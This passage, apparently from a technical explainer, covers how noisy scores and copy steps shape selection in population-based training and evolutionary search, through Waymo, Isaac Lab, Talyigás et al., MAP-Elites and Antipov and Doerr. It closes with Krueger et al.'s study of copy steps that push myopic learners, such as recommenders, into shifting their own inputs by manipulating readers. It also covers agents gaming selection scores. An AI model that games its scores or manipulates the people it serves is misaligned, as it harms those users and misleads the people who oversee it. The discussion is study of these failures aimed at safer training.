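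The best agent in a population of eight beat the best of eight independent runs on every task. On the single-arm version of the hardest task, none of the independent runs reached the 1 cm tolerance. But the independent runs had no copying or mutation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a separate selection score.

The separation could matter because reward weights can grow during training. In one run with two arms, the highest-scoring agent finished with all five weights 10% to 50% above their initial values. If the copy step had ranked agents by reward, this agent would have had at least a 10% lead over one that made the same movements with the initial weights.

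Raising all five weights may also have had much the same effect as lowering the penalty for fast joint movement, which is not among the mutated weights, because training rescales the rewards. We can't tell from one agent in one run whether selection favoured this, but Petrenko and colleagues warn that their agents push the robots to their limits and could damage real equipment. The selection score counts successes in simulation, not wear, so gentler agents gain no advantage.

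### Copying only beyond a margin

NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training robots in simulation, contains a new implementation of the DexPBT algorithm with a different copy rule. DexPBT always replaces the bottom 30% of the population with copies from the top 30%, however close their scores are. The Isaac Lab documentation, Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training*, instead sets a margin around the population's mean score:

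$$\text{margin} = \max(0.1\sigma,\ 0.025)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and 0.1 and 0.025 are the example settings. Members that score above the mean by more than the margin are leaders, and those below it by more than the margin are underperformers. Each underperformer copies a random leader and mutates. If there are no leaders, it just mutates. All other members continue unchanged.

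The documentation recommends larger margins to keep the population diverse. Larger margins also guard against noise, because small differences in score are the most likely to be due to luck. If every member is within 0.025 of the mean, no copying takes place.

However, this guard is weak with the example settings. In a large population with normally distributed scores, only 8% of members lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean, so when that part of the rule sets the margin, 46% of the population count as underperformers. This would happen even if all members were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, because luck would then determine $\sigma$ as well. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 would reduce the share of underperformers to 16%, but the rule still couldn't distinguish luck from quality.

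The fixed margin of 0.025 can prevent most copying due to chance if the designer knows how noisy the scores are. If the scores of equally good members vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 1% of them fall outside the margin, and copying nearly stops. But the example in the documentation counts consecutive successes, and if those counts vary by whole successes, a margin of 0.025 has almost no effect.

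### Waymo's pedestrian detector

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, worked with DeepMind on a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of people present that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are people.

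Recall or the number of false positives would be easy to game on its own. A network that draws boxes everywhere finds everyone, while one that draws boxes only at very high confidence produces few false positives but misses people. The goal was therefore to reduce false positives while keeping recall above 99%. A copy step can rank networks directly by a combination like this. The resulting network had 24% fewer false positives than a hand-tuned one, with recall still high, and the new training schedule took half the time and resources of the old one.

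With a strict threshold, luck can determine whether a network near the limit passes. If the test contains 1,000 people and the threshold is 99% recall, a network with a true recall of 98.8% will still pass about a third of the time, by finding at least 990 of them.

Waymo was concerned that its networks would memorise answers, so it trained them on one set of examples, had them compete on a second, and verified final performance on a third, held-out set. It had to test the networks every 15 minutes, or 672 times a week, which gives selection many chances to overfit to the second set.

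Chen also reports that copying put networks that improve late at a disadvantage. Waymo responded by dividing the population into "niches" and having networks compete only within their own niche, so a slow improver faced fewer rivals. Waymo also tried fitness sharing, which favors networks that differ from the rest. This deliberately adds something other than quality to the selection score, so it can favor a network that is unusual because it is bad. The post doesn't give separate results for either method, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the 24%.

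### Wins depend on the opponents

A win in Capture the Flag is harder to fake than an internal reward, but it measures an agent only against the opponents it meets, which can be misleading. Suppose a population of 30 plays rock-paper-scissors, with 18 members always playing rock, six always playing paper and six always playing scissors. If each plays all the others and a draw counts as half a win, paper players score 71%, rock players 50% and scissors players 29%. Elo would rate paper highest, so scissors players would copy paper players, even though scissors beats paper. Once most of the population played paper, scissors would be the best choice.

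Capture the Flag is less circular than this, and random maps and a varied population make narrow strategies less useful. Still, selection had not removed one weakness, the agents' predictable routes. Two professional games testers played against a fixed pair of agents on a single map that the agents had never trained on. The testers mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently, but they won only 25% of the time when the map changed every match. Predictable routes had probably harmed the agents little in training, where opponents couldn't prepare for a particular map.

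Jaderberg and colleagues used human players and the game's scripted opponents only for evaluation, like held-out questions. Training against them might have removed some of the agents' weaknesses, but wins against them would then have influenced which agents were copied, and a new test would have needed new opponents.

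## Noisy evolutionary search: how hard to select and whether to retest

Even when scores can't be gamed, the designer of an evolutionary search has to decide how many members to copy from and whether to retest a high scorer before relying on its score. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied both choices in models where the score differs from true quality only by chance.

### When stronger selection slows progress

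According to the breeder's equation, copying from a smaller top fraction gives a larger gain in the next generation, because the selected parents have a bigger lead. Talyigás and colleagues show that over many generations the effect can reverse. Each generation in their model has three steps:

1. Each of $K$ parents has the same number of offspring, for a total of $N$.
2. Each offspring inherits its parent's quality plus a random mutation, which is as likely to lower quality as to raise it. Its score is its quality plus luck.
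3. The $K$ offspring with the highest scores become the next parents. All other offspring drop out, and so do the old parents.

An exponent, $\gamma$, describes how strict the selection is:

$$K = N^{\gamma}$$

With 10,000 offspring, $\gamma = 0.75$ gives 1,000 parents, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives 100, and $\gamma = 0.25$ gives 10, so a lower $\gamma$ means stricter selection.

Stricter selection helps at first because each parent has more offspring, and the best of many mutations is larger than the best of a few. If the best offspring always survives, the top quality in the population rises each generation by about $\ln(N/K)$ times the average mutation size. This factor is 2.3 with 1,000 parents and 4.6 with 100.

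But the best offspring survives only if its score is high enough. Suppose 10,000 offspring come from equally good parents, and luck varies three times as much as mutation. Let both follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal one. The best mutation then adds about 8.5 units of quality, but about 330 offspring score higher than 8.5, nearly all through luck. The offspring with the best mutation has an 84% chance of reaching the top 1,000, a 15% chance of reaching the top 100, and a 1.5% chance of reaching the top 10.

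Only offspring with exceptional luck therefore survive a very strict cut-off. Hardly any offspring have exceptional mutations, so it is unlikely that any of these are also exceptionally lucky. The survivors come from the far more numerous ordinary offspring, and the population loses its best new mutations in almost every generation. Talyigás and colleagues call this "selection of the luckiest". With a milder cut-off, the best offspring nearly always survives, which they call "selection of the fittest".

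In the Laplace case, they derive the exponent at which progress is fastest:

$$\gamma_c = \frac{k}{k+1}\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{2 - k\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the standard deviation of mutation divided by that of luck, and $k$ is $1/\mu$ rounded down. If luck varies three times as much as mutation, then $\mu = 1/3$ and $k = 3$, so $\gamma_c = \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The best number of parents is then the square root of the number of offspring. Their formula for the speed of progress gives these values for 10,000 offspring:

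| Parents | Offspring per parent | Long-run gain per generation, in average mutation sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

The best cut-off depends on how noisy the score is. If luck varies ten times as much as mutation, $\gamma_c$ rises to 0.82, which means selecting about 1,900 parents out of 10,000. If luck varies less than mutation, $\gamma_c$ is zero, and it is best to select a small number of parents that doesn't grow with the population.

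These formulas describe the limit of extremely large populations, and results approach that limit very slowly as the population grows. The table shows the shape of the trade-off, but a population of 10,000 may progress fastest with a number of parents quite different from 100. Simulations with 100,000 offspring do show progress peaking at intermediate strictness, for both Laplace and normal distributions. The populations of 8 to 80 networks in the previous sections are too small for a designer to use the formulas to choose what fraction to copy.

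The model also leaves out learning between copy steps. A population that learns can make progress even if every copy step picks winners at random. Learning also creates differences between members, for example through luck in exploration, and copies inherit them. If these differences are large compared with the noise, stricter selection is less risky than one would estimate from the size of the hyperparameter mutations alone.

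The model also replaces the whole population every generation, while truncation in population-based training leaves most members in place. "Quality" in the model means whatever offspring inherit, which may include a way of gaming the score, so faster progress could also mean more gaming.

### Luck alone leaves a single ancestor

Strict selection also reduces diversity. Talyigás and colleagues measure this by how many generations back, on average, two randomly chosen members have their most recent common ancestor, and they call this number the effective population size. Under selection of the luckiest, it is about $1/\mu$. If luck varies three times as much as mutation, two members share an ancestor about three generations back on average, whether the population has ten thousand members or ten million. Under selection of the fittest, the number grows with the logarithm of the population size,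 because the ancestors come from a larger group of good members.

Reducing noise can lower diversity. Under selection of the luckiest, less noise speeds up progress but makes the common ancestor more recent, moving it from about ten generations ago to three when the noise falls from ten times the variation of mutation to three times. Once the noise is low enough that the best offspring survive, reducing it further increases diversity. The formulas for ancestry come from a similar model that is easier to solve, but simulations of the original model match their general shape.

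Copying can wipe out diversity even if no member is better than any other. In the first example, copies of the two highest scorers fill all ten places each night. If all ten language models are equally good, the two winners are random. After the first night, five models descend from each winner. The next two winners come from the same family with probability 4/9, and if they do, the other family disappears. On average, all ten models descend from one of the originals after a little over three nights.

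Gentler copying only slows this down. Suppose the bottom eight members in a population of 40 each copy a random member of the top eight. Two members picked at random then have about a 1.5% chance of sharing a parent from the last copy step. If the ranking is pure luck, the whole population descends from one original member after roughly 130 copy steps. A billion-step training run that copies every million steps has a thousand copy steps, more than enough for this to happen.

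A family tree that leads back to a single founder, such as those Jaderberg and colleagues drew for their Atari and image-generator populations, is therefore weak evidence that the founder was better than the rest. The founder's descendants may have taken over because it was better, because they had a run of lucky tests, or both. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could save a member of each early lineage, continue training them separately and compare the results.

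### Keeping a score or refreshing it

Talyigás and colleagues' model does not carry scores over from one generation to the next. Many search algorithms instead use elitism, keeping the best member unchanged until a better one replaces it. The designer then has to decide whether to keep that member's old score as well.

Suppose the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the one-test example, and a champion won its place with a score 4 points above its true quality. The table gives the chance that a challenger, tested once, beats the champion's stored score, and the chance that it beats the champion's score on a fresh test.

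| Challenger's true quality | Beats the stored score | Beats a fresh score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better than the champion | 6.7% | 64% |
| Equal | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 point worse | 0.6% | 36% |

If the champion's stored score was lucky, most better challengers fail to replace it. Retesting the champion lets more of them succeed, but also gives a worse challenger more than a one-in-three chance of replacing it. Averaging several tests of both the champion and the challenger would reduce both kinds of mistake, but would require more evaluations.

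*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used repeated tests to pick the champion. It evolved networks with over four million weights to play Atari games, without any gradient steps. Each generation had about a thousand networks, and each network played one game. The top scorers became parents, and each offspring was a copy of a randomly chosen parent with small random changes to all its weights.

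One network in each generation survived unchanged. To choose it, Such and colleagues had the ten highest scorers play 30 more games each and kept the one with the highest average. Averaging 30 games reduces the standard deviation of the noise to less than a fifth of that for a single game. The 300 extra games added roughly 30% to the games played per generation, and Such and colleagues counted them against the training budget.

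The retest only affects which network becomes champion. The other parents were still selected on their score from a single game, and a good network that had an unlucky game might never reach the top ten. The algorithm did about as well overall as the leading reinforcement learning methods of the time on 13 games, but that comparison doesn't show how much the retest contributed. Such and colleagues took the highest-scoring champion from each training run and reported its average score over 200 new games, so luck during training didn't inflate the results.

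### Grids that collect lucky entries

Stored scores cause more trouble in quality-diversity algorithms, which search for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. MAP-Elites, the most widely used, divides possible behaviours into the cells of a grid. For a walking robot, a cell might represent a certain way of using its legs. A new solution enters the grid if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the solution already there.

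If each solution is tested only once, every cell keeps the solution with the best combination of quality and luck. When 100 equally good solutions compete for a cell, the survivor's stored score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise too high. Noise can also affect the measured behaviour, so a solution may occupy a cell where it doesn't usually belong. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes the result as a collection made up mostly of lucky solutions that perform below their scores.

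To find out how good such a collection really is, researchers retest every solution many times and use the results to sort the solutions into a new grid. Earlier studies averaged 50 tests per solution, while Flageat and Cully use the median of 512. They don't count these tests as part of the search, because the search algorithm never uses the results. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call the original grid "illusory" and the new one "corrected".

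Some solutions have noisier scores than others. For example, a robot that hops on one leg is more likely to fall from an awkward starting position than one that uses both legs equally. Averaging more tests gives a better estimate of a solution's performance but doesn't by itself favour consistent solutions. Grillotti and colleagues developed ARIA, a tool that makes the solutions in a finished collection behave more consistently. It can also find new solutions for the grid.

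Flageat and Cully compare several ways to deal with lucky entries during the search itself:

- MAP-Elites-sampling tests each new solution a fixed number of times and uses the average. This helps a lot, but spends as many tests on hopeless solutions as on promising ones.
- Adaptive sampling retests a solution each time a new one challenges it, and discards solutions that keep landing outside their cell. It needs fewer tests but has to run many of them one after another, which makes it slow.
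- Deep-Grid keeps several solutions in each cell, and any new arrival can overwrite one of them, however high its score. Lucky solutions therefore don't stay for ever, but the best ones may not either, and the search struggles to settle on them.
- Archive-sampling, one of Flageat and Cully's own methods, empties the grid in every round, tests every solution in it once more and sorts them back in.

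Retesting a whole grid used to take too much computation for most purposes. Newer simulators that run on graphics processors can run 10 to 100 times as many tests in the same time, and a search that runs its tests in parallel can retest everything without taking much longer. For a fair comparison, Flageat and Cully gave each method the same number of tests per round, including retests. In their benchmark, standard MAP-Elites again did poorly under noise, while Deep-Grid and the new methods did well.

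### When retesting makes things worse

Theorists have found problems on which retesting is harmful, even though it seems the safer choice. Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analyse the (1+1) EA, one of the simplest evolutionary algorithms. It has a single parent and makes one mutated copy at a time, which replaces the parent if it scores at least as high.

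The test problem is LeadingOnes, a standard benchmark. A candidate is a string of $n$ digits, each zero or one, and its true score is the number of ones before the first zero. In the simplest version, mutation flips one randomly chosen digit. Noise also flips one random digit, with probability $q$, but only for scoring, so the candidate itself doesn't change.

If the algorithm tests each candidate once and stores its score, Antipov and Doerr prove that the average number of steps until it finds the best candidate and scores it correctly is at most

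$$\frac{(1+q)\,n^2}{(1-q)^2} + \frac{3q}{2(1-q)}$$

For $n = 100$, this gives 10,000 steps without noise and about 60,000 if noise affects half of all tests. In both cases, the limit grows with the square of $n$.

The version that retests the parent at every step tolerates far less noise. Dirk Sudholt showed earlier that its running time grows faster than any power of $n$ unless the probability of noise is at most on the order of $\ln(n)/n^2$. For $n = 100$, that is about one test in 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

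A candidate with 90 leading ones out of 100 shows why. Suppose noise affects 1% of tests. Nine out of ten mutations turn one of the leading ones into a zero, which damages the candidate. With retesting, a damaged copy can still win if noise makes the parent look even worse. This happens in about one step in 250 and lowers the score by around 30 points on average. Improvements are more frequent, at one step in 100, but typically add only about 2 points. On average, the search loses about six times as much as it gains, so its score tends to fall.

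If the algorithm stores the score of 90 instead, a damaged copy can win only if noise flips back the digit that mutation damaged. This happens in about one step in 11,000. The stored score of 90 is then too high, but it prevents further decline, because the next copy also needs at least 90 to win. The search stays where it is until a mutation repairs the damage.

In Antipov and Doerr's experiments, $n$ ranged from 8 to 512, and both mutation and noise could flip several digits at once. At the highest noise level, where noise affected about 63% of tests, the version with stored scores found the best solution within the limit of $100n^2$ steps in all but one run, which needed about 1.4 times the limit. The version with retesting reached less than 10% of the maximum score on average at $n = 512$. This noise level is higher than their proof covers, so the proven limits are probably too cautious.

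Antipov and Doerr describe their analysis as the first of its kind for a problem with a single objective, although *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2013) had stated a similar result for a simpler benchmark, OneMax, where the score is the number of ones. With stored scores, the (1+1) EA can solve OneMax in time that grows no faster than some power of $n$ even if noise affects nearly every test, but with retesting it can do so only if the probability of noise is at most of the order of $\ln(n)/n$.

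Qian and colleagues also found that requiring a margin can offset the harm from retesting. If a copy has to beat its parent by at least 1 point, the algorithm tolerates noise in at least 18% of tests. With a margin of 2 points, it tolerates nearly as much noise as with stored scores. With a margin that varies at random, it tolerates any amount of this kind of noise. Margins in population-based training and acceptance tests for language models that rewrite their own instructions apply the same idea.

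Sometimes an algorithm benefits from accepting a worse candidate. Qian and colleagues found that noise made the search faster on Trap, a benchmark where the score rewards zeros but the best solution is all ones. Exact scores always lead the search away from that solution, but noise sometimes lets it accept a lower-scoring candidate that is closer.

### When a stored score is within reach

The argument for stored scores depends on the kind of noise. In LeadingOnes, a wrong score is always the correct score of another candidate, usually one that differs by only a digit or two. A mutation can therefore produce a candidate that reaches a stored score that is too high. Antipov and Doerr expect stored scores to work on other problems too, as long as mutation changes the score more than noise does.

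Luck in a game or an exam can behave differently. Suppose a language model answers 78% of all possible questions correctly but scores 84% on one set that suits it. There may be no small change that raises its true score to 84%, in which case a stored score would block real improvements for a long time. Noise is more likely to exceed real differences in quality late in training, when members differ little and a mutation hardly changes their quality.

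Antipov and Doerr themselves point to a case where stored scores fail. An ant-colony algorithm, which builds routes by reinforcing paths that worked well before, essentially can't solve shortest-path problems with random travel times if it never retests its best route. One lucky trip can make a slow route look fast, and other routes may never match its recorded time. With retesting, the algorithm handles the same noise well.

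### More generations or more tests

Extra tests use up evaluations that could go towards more generations, even when they make the ranking more accurate. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, study this trade-off for CMA-ES, an algorithm that searches for the list of numbers that scores best. In each generation, it draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones.

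When tuning 40 parameters, CMA-ES normally draws 15 candidates per generation. With 4,000 tests, it can run 266 generations if it tests each candidate once, 53 if it tests each five times, and 26 if it tests each ten times.

Retesting candidates leaves fewer generations to run, and how much it improves selection depends on how far apart the candidates are. If two candidates differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, a single test of each puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time. Ten tests of each reduce this to 13%, and 22 bring it below 5%. If the gap is half as large, getting below 5% takes 87 tests of each. Most of the doubtful cases lie near the selection cut-off, where gaps tend to be small. Gaps also shrink as the search nears a solution and the candidates become more alike.

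Wang and Lu propose giving doubtful candidates partial weight instead of retesting them all. A candidate that scores just above the cut-off might score just below it if tested again, so it should influence the next generation less than a clear winner. To estimate how much less, their method retests at most one candidate per generation and records how much retested scores vary. It then uses that record to simulate 32 alternative rankings and averages the weight each candidate would receive across them. With the same 4,000 tests, it can still complete 250 generations.

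On 15 benchmark functions where noise often changes the ranking, this method and plain CMA-ES generally ended closer to the best solution than methods that spent more of the budget on retests. On tasks with more reliable rankings, such as balancing a pole on a cart, this method did worse than plain CMA-ES. Wang and Lu therefore added a brief check at the start that switches to plain CMA-ES if the ranking changes little on a retest.

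Across 30 benchmark functions and six other tasks, the version with the check beat CMA-ES with ten tests per candidate in 86% of comparisons, and CMA-ES with five tests in 79%. It beat plain CMA-ES in only 54%, so most of its advantage over repeated testing seems to come from having more generations, and less of it from the partial weights.

These results may not carry over to algorithms that copy whole networks. CMA-ES moves its sampling distribution towards a weighted average of several candidates and draws new candidates every generation, so one lucky score has a limited effect and later generations can correct it. When a copy step overwrites a good network with one that scored well by luck, the good network's weights are lost unless the designer has saved them.

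Wang and Lu's comparison also counts only the compute used for tests, but in population-based training, much of the compute can go to training the members between tests. Suppose training a member from one copy step to the next takes as much compute as 100 tests. Testing each member 16 times instead of once then raises total compute by only 15%, while in the worked example it raised the selected members' lead in quality by more than 60%. If training took no compute, the same retests would multiply the total by 16, and the designer would probably do better to run more generations.

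## An experiment in which copying brought out behaviour the learner was meant to ignore

The models of noisy search in the previous section assume that a member's behaviour doesn't affect its next test, but in practice it often does. For example, a news site might score its recommender on how well it predicts which articles readers click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who visits the site and what they like so that clicks become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that copying the top performers can push learners towards the second method even when their training gives them no reason to use it.

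### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own outputs cause. The change can be welcome, as when an alarm helps drivers avoid the collision it predicted. A recommender can also cause an unintended shift by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict.

An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. For example, any network could do better on a test by memorising the answers, so the incentive to memorise is present, but researchers hide it by keeping the test out of training.

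A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these tasks unit tests, like the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

Both tests concern myopic learners, which are trained only on their present reward or error. Such a learner can't benefit from changing its future inputs, because the benefit arrives after training has counted the reward. Myopia therefore seems a sure way to stop a recommender from manipulating its readers, even if its designers can't list all the ways it might do so. Recommendations may still change readers' tastes by accident, but training shouldn't favour them for doing so.

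### A guess that makes the next target easier

In the first test, a learner guesses two numbers every round with no information to go on. The second number always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first depends on a switch that the learner can't see. When the switch is on, the first number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. When the switch is off, the first number is exactly 0. Since the loss is the squared error, the best guess for the current round is 0 for both numbers.

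The learner can also make the next round easier by guessing more than 0.5 for the second number, which means the switch will be off in that round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error in the current round and removes $\sigma^2$ from it in the next. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has an expected loss of 2 per round, while one that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has a loss of about 1.25.

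Ordinary training doesn't lead to this trick, because each training step compares a guess only with the number it was supposed to match in that round. On average, this pulls the second guess back towards 0.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

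| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns half a point more now and costs a full point in the next round. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ earns on average

$$\frac{p-1}{2}$$

per round, so always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −1/2. The agent can't see its previous move, and its whole policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting.

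Confusingly, defecting is the right answer in this test, because cooperating means giving up reward now for a better situation later, which a myopic learner is not supposed to do. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of an action according to the reward that follows. They set it to count only the immediate reward, which pushes the agent towards defecting because defecting gives a higher reward in both rows of the table.

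### Adding the copy step

Without copying, the learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop around the ordinary training. The bottom 20% copied the top 20%, and mutation changed the learning rate. The selection score was the reward, or the negative loss, on the last step before copying. The learners now often failed, although the tasks and the measure of performance had not changed.

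Failures became more common with shorter intervals between copy steps and with larger populations (sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents in the prisoner's dilemma). Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. Shorter intervals give the copy step more chances to shape the population, and larger populations are more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator whose copies can spread.

Suppose half the members of a population cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and these rates stay fixed over the last two moves of an interval. A member of either kind has a 9% chance of earning 1/2, by defecting just after it cooperated, and a 9% chance of earning −1, by cooperating just after it defected. Otherwise, the habitual cooperators nearly always earn 0 and the habitual defectors −1/2. In a large population, cooperators therefore make up 77% of the top 20%, and defectors 77% of the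 bottom 20%. One copy step raises the cooperators' share from 50% to 61%, even though the score comes from a single move and is very noisy.

Between copy steps, REINFORCE pushes every member back towards defecting. This probably also helps explain why long intervals prevent failure. If training has turned all members into defectors by the next copy step, there are no cooperators left to copy.

An earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, described training with an outer loop as creating a hidden incentive. The 2020 paper instead describes the outer loop as revealing an incentive that was present from the start.

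### Why failure occurs with an interval of one step

Krueger and colleagues propose at least two mechanisms. One is that the copy step has a longer horizon than ordinary training. Ordinary training uses each reward separately, but copying depends on a member's performance after several moves, when its earlier moves have had consequences.

This can't explain why agents also failed when the copy step came after every move. The second mechanism is a correlation between a member's current policy and the situation its past moves created. A member that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its reward tends to be higher. The copy step ranks members by reward and doesn't separate the effect of the current move from that of the previous one.

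Krueger and colleagues give an example with five members and no training between moves. All five cooperate until one switches to defecting. They work through two moves and write that the cycle then repeats. The table continues the example under the same rules. After each move, the lowest scorer copies the highest scorer's policy, but its own last move still determines its next reward.

| Move | Member 1 | Member 2 | Members 3–5 | Copy step |
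|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 2 copies 1 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 copies 2, no change |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 copies a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 copies a cooperator, no change |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 copies a cooperator |
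| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 2 copies a cooperator, no change |

A new defector gains half a point once, because its previous move was cooperative. After that it plays against its own defections, and the cooperators overtake it. By the sixth move everyone cooperates again, and from the seventh everyone earns 0.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a single cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first move and the copy step immediately overwrites it. But the populations in the experiment started out mixed. The random starting values gave about two-thirds of the agents a 27% to 73% chance of defecting, so from the beginning there were cooperative tendencies to select.

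### Testing the two mechanisms separately

Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments, each with an algorithm that has only one of the two properties. The first replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop, which adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over the last $T$ moves. Compared with always defecting, always cooperating costs half a point on each of the $T$ moves and returns a full point after each one. The return on the last move comes too late to count. The net gain is

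$$(T-1)-\frac{T}{2} = \frac{T}{2}-1$$

which is −1/2 for one move, zero for two and 4 for ten. In the experiment, agents showed non-myopic behaviour only when $T$ was greater than 1. A longer horizon can therefore reveal the incentive without any copying, but it can't explain the failures of population-based training at an interval of one.

The second control used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again made it count only the immediate reward, and had it choose at random 10% of the time. If an agent tried both actions equally often, whatever its previous move, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect.

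But an agent that mostly takes the action with the higher estimate repeats itself, so its defections and its cooperative moves both mostly follow moves of the same kind. The average reward for each action therefore includes part of the effect of the previous move. Q-learning here resembles evidential decision theory, which values an action by what taking it would indicate about the world, including things the action didn't cause. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it learns from moves drawn from its current policy. That policy defects with a fixed probability, so one move carries no information about the one before.

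The Q-learning result depended on a contrived start. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection, and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. With it, 10 of 30 learned to cooperate most of the time, and both of their estimates stayed near −0.07. Since a defection earns either 1/2 or −1/2, an average of −0.07 means that about 57% of their defections followed another defection.

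Such an agent can keep switching between cooperating and defecting. When its estimate for defecting rises above the one for cooperating, it starts to defect and soon earns −1/2 several times. The estimate for defecting then falls, and the agent returns to cooperating. The pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues haven't proved that it lasts indefinitely.

So even with the weight on future rewards set to zero, whether a learner behaves myopically can depend on which of two standard algorithms it uses.

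### Context swapping

The proposed remedy is context swapping, in which each learner acts once in its own instance of the environment and then moves to the next, while another learner takes its place. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same instance before the next ranking.

With swapping, a cooperative move still lowers a member's current reward by half a point and adds a full point to the next reward in that environment, but a rival receives that next reward. Because the copy step compares members with each other, helping a rival makes a member less likely to be copied. In the mixed population above, habitual cooperators average −0.05 without swapping and habitual defectors average −0.45. If each learner is equally likely to follow a cooperator or a defector, swapping exactly reverses these averages.

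The same reasoning applies when all members share one environment, such as several recommenders that take turns serving the same readers. If one of them makes the readers more predictable, the others benefit too, so it gains no advantage in the copy step.

Context swapping reduced cooperation in both unit tests to almost the level seen without copying, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. However, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were 10 learners and copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but luck may have played a part, since a few lucky rewards can spread a cooperator's copies widely in such a small population.

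Swapping also suggests a more general safeguard, which is to score every member in a fresh environment that it hasn't influenced. Members that made their own environment easier would lose that advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer would draw the previous move at random before scoring, and defectors would then rank higher on average. The environment has to be fresh at every scoring, because a copy inherits its parent's behaviour and can change its new environment in the same way. The copy's score may drop at first, as if its parent had merely been lucky, because it starts in the losing member's environment.

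### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

1. A reader arrives. Types with higher loyalty to the site are more likely to appear.
2. A small neural network sees the reader's type, predicts which type of article the reader will click, and puts an article at the top.
3. The reader clicks an article according to that type's interests.
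4. The type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article rises slightly.

Under the model's rules, both the audience and its interests therefore change even without copying. Krueger and colleagues tested whether copying would increase the change. They trained 20 networks, each with its own simulated readers, ranked the networks by accuracy every 10 steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without copying. They left out mutation, so any difference came from copying alone.

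Copying made the networks more accurate and faster to train. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically almost entirely one type of reader.

Part of this could be a side effect of better recommendations. In this model, a recommender that shows readers what they like increases their loyalty faster, whether or not selection favours changing the audience. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, the networks in the copying populations caused less change than the others, and above 60% they caused more. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong networks exploit the revealed incentive.

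That conclusion is less certain than the unit test results. The comparison averages over all trials, learners and time steps. Populations that copy reach a given accuracy sooner, so their readers have had less time to change, which may be why copying appeared to reduce the shift at low accuracy. The overall pattern also appeared only when the mix of reader types was roughly even at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

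Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift in populations that copied, and it made learning harder in those that didn't. The separate groups of readers become less alike over time, so a recommendation that suits one group may be wrong for another. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this environment. It works best when the environments stay similar, which is hard to arrange with real audiences.

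### From toy tasks to real training

The unit tests show that a learner can behave as intended on its own but stop doing so when someone adds a copy step, even though the reward and task stay the same. One example is enough to show this is possible, and the tasks are simple enough to leave few other explanations. A designer who has shown that a learner is myopic therefore has to show it again for the whole training procedure, including any selection between runs.

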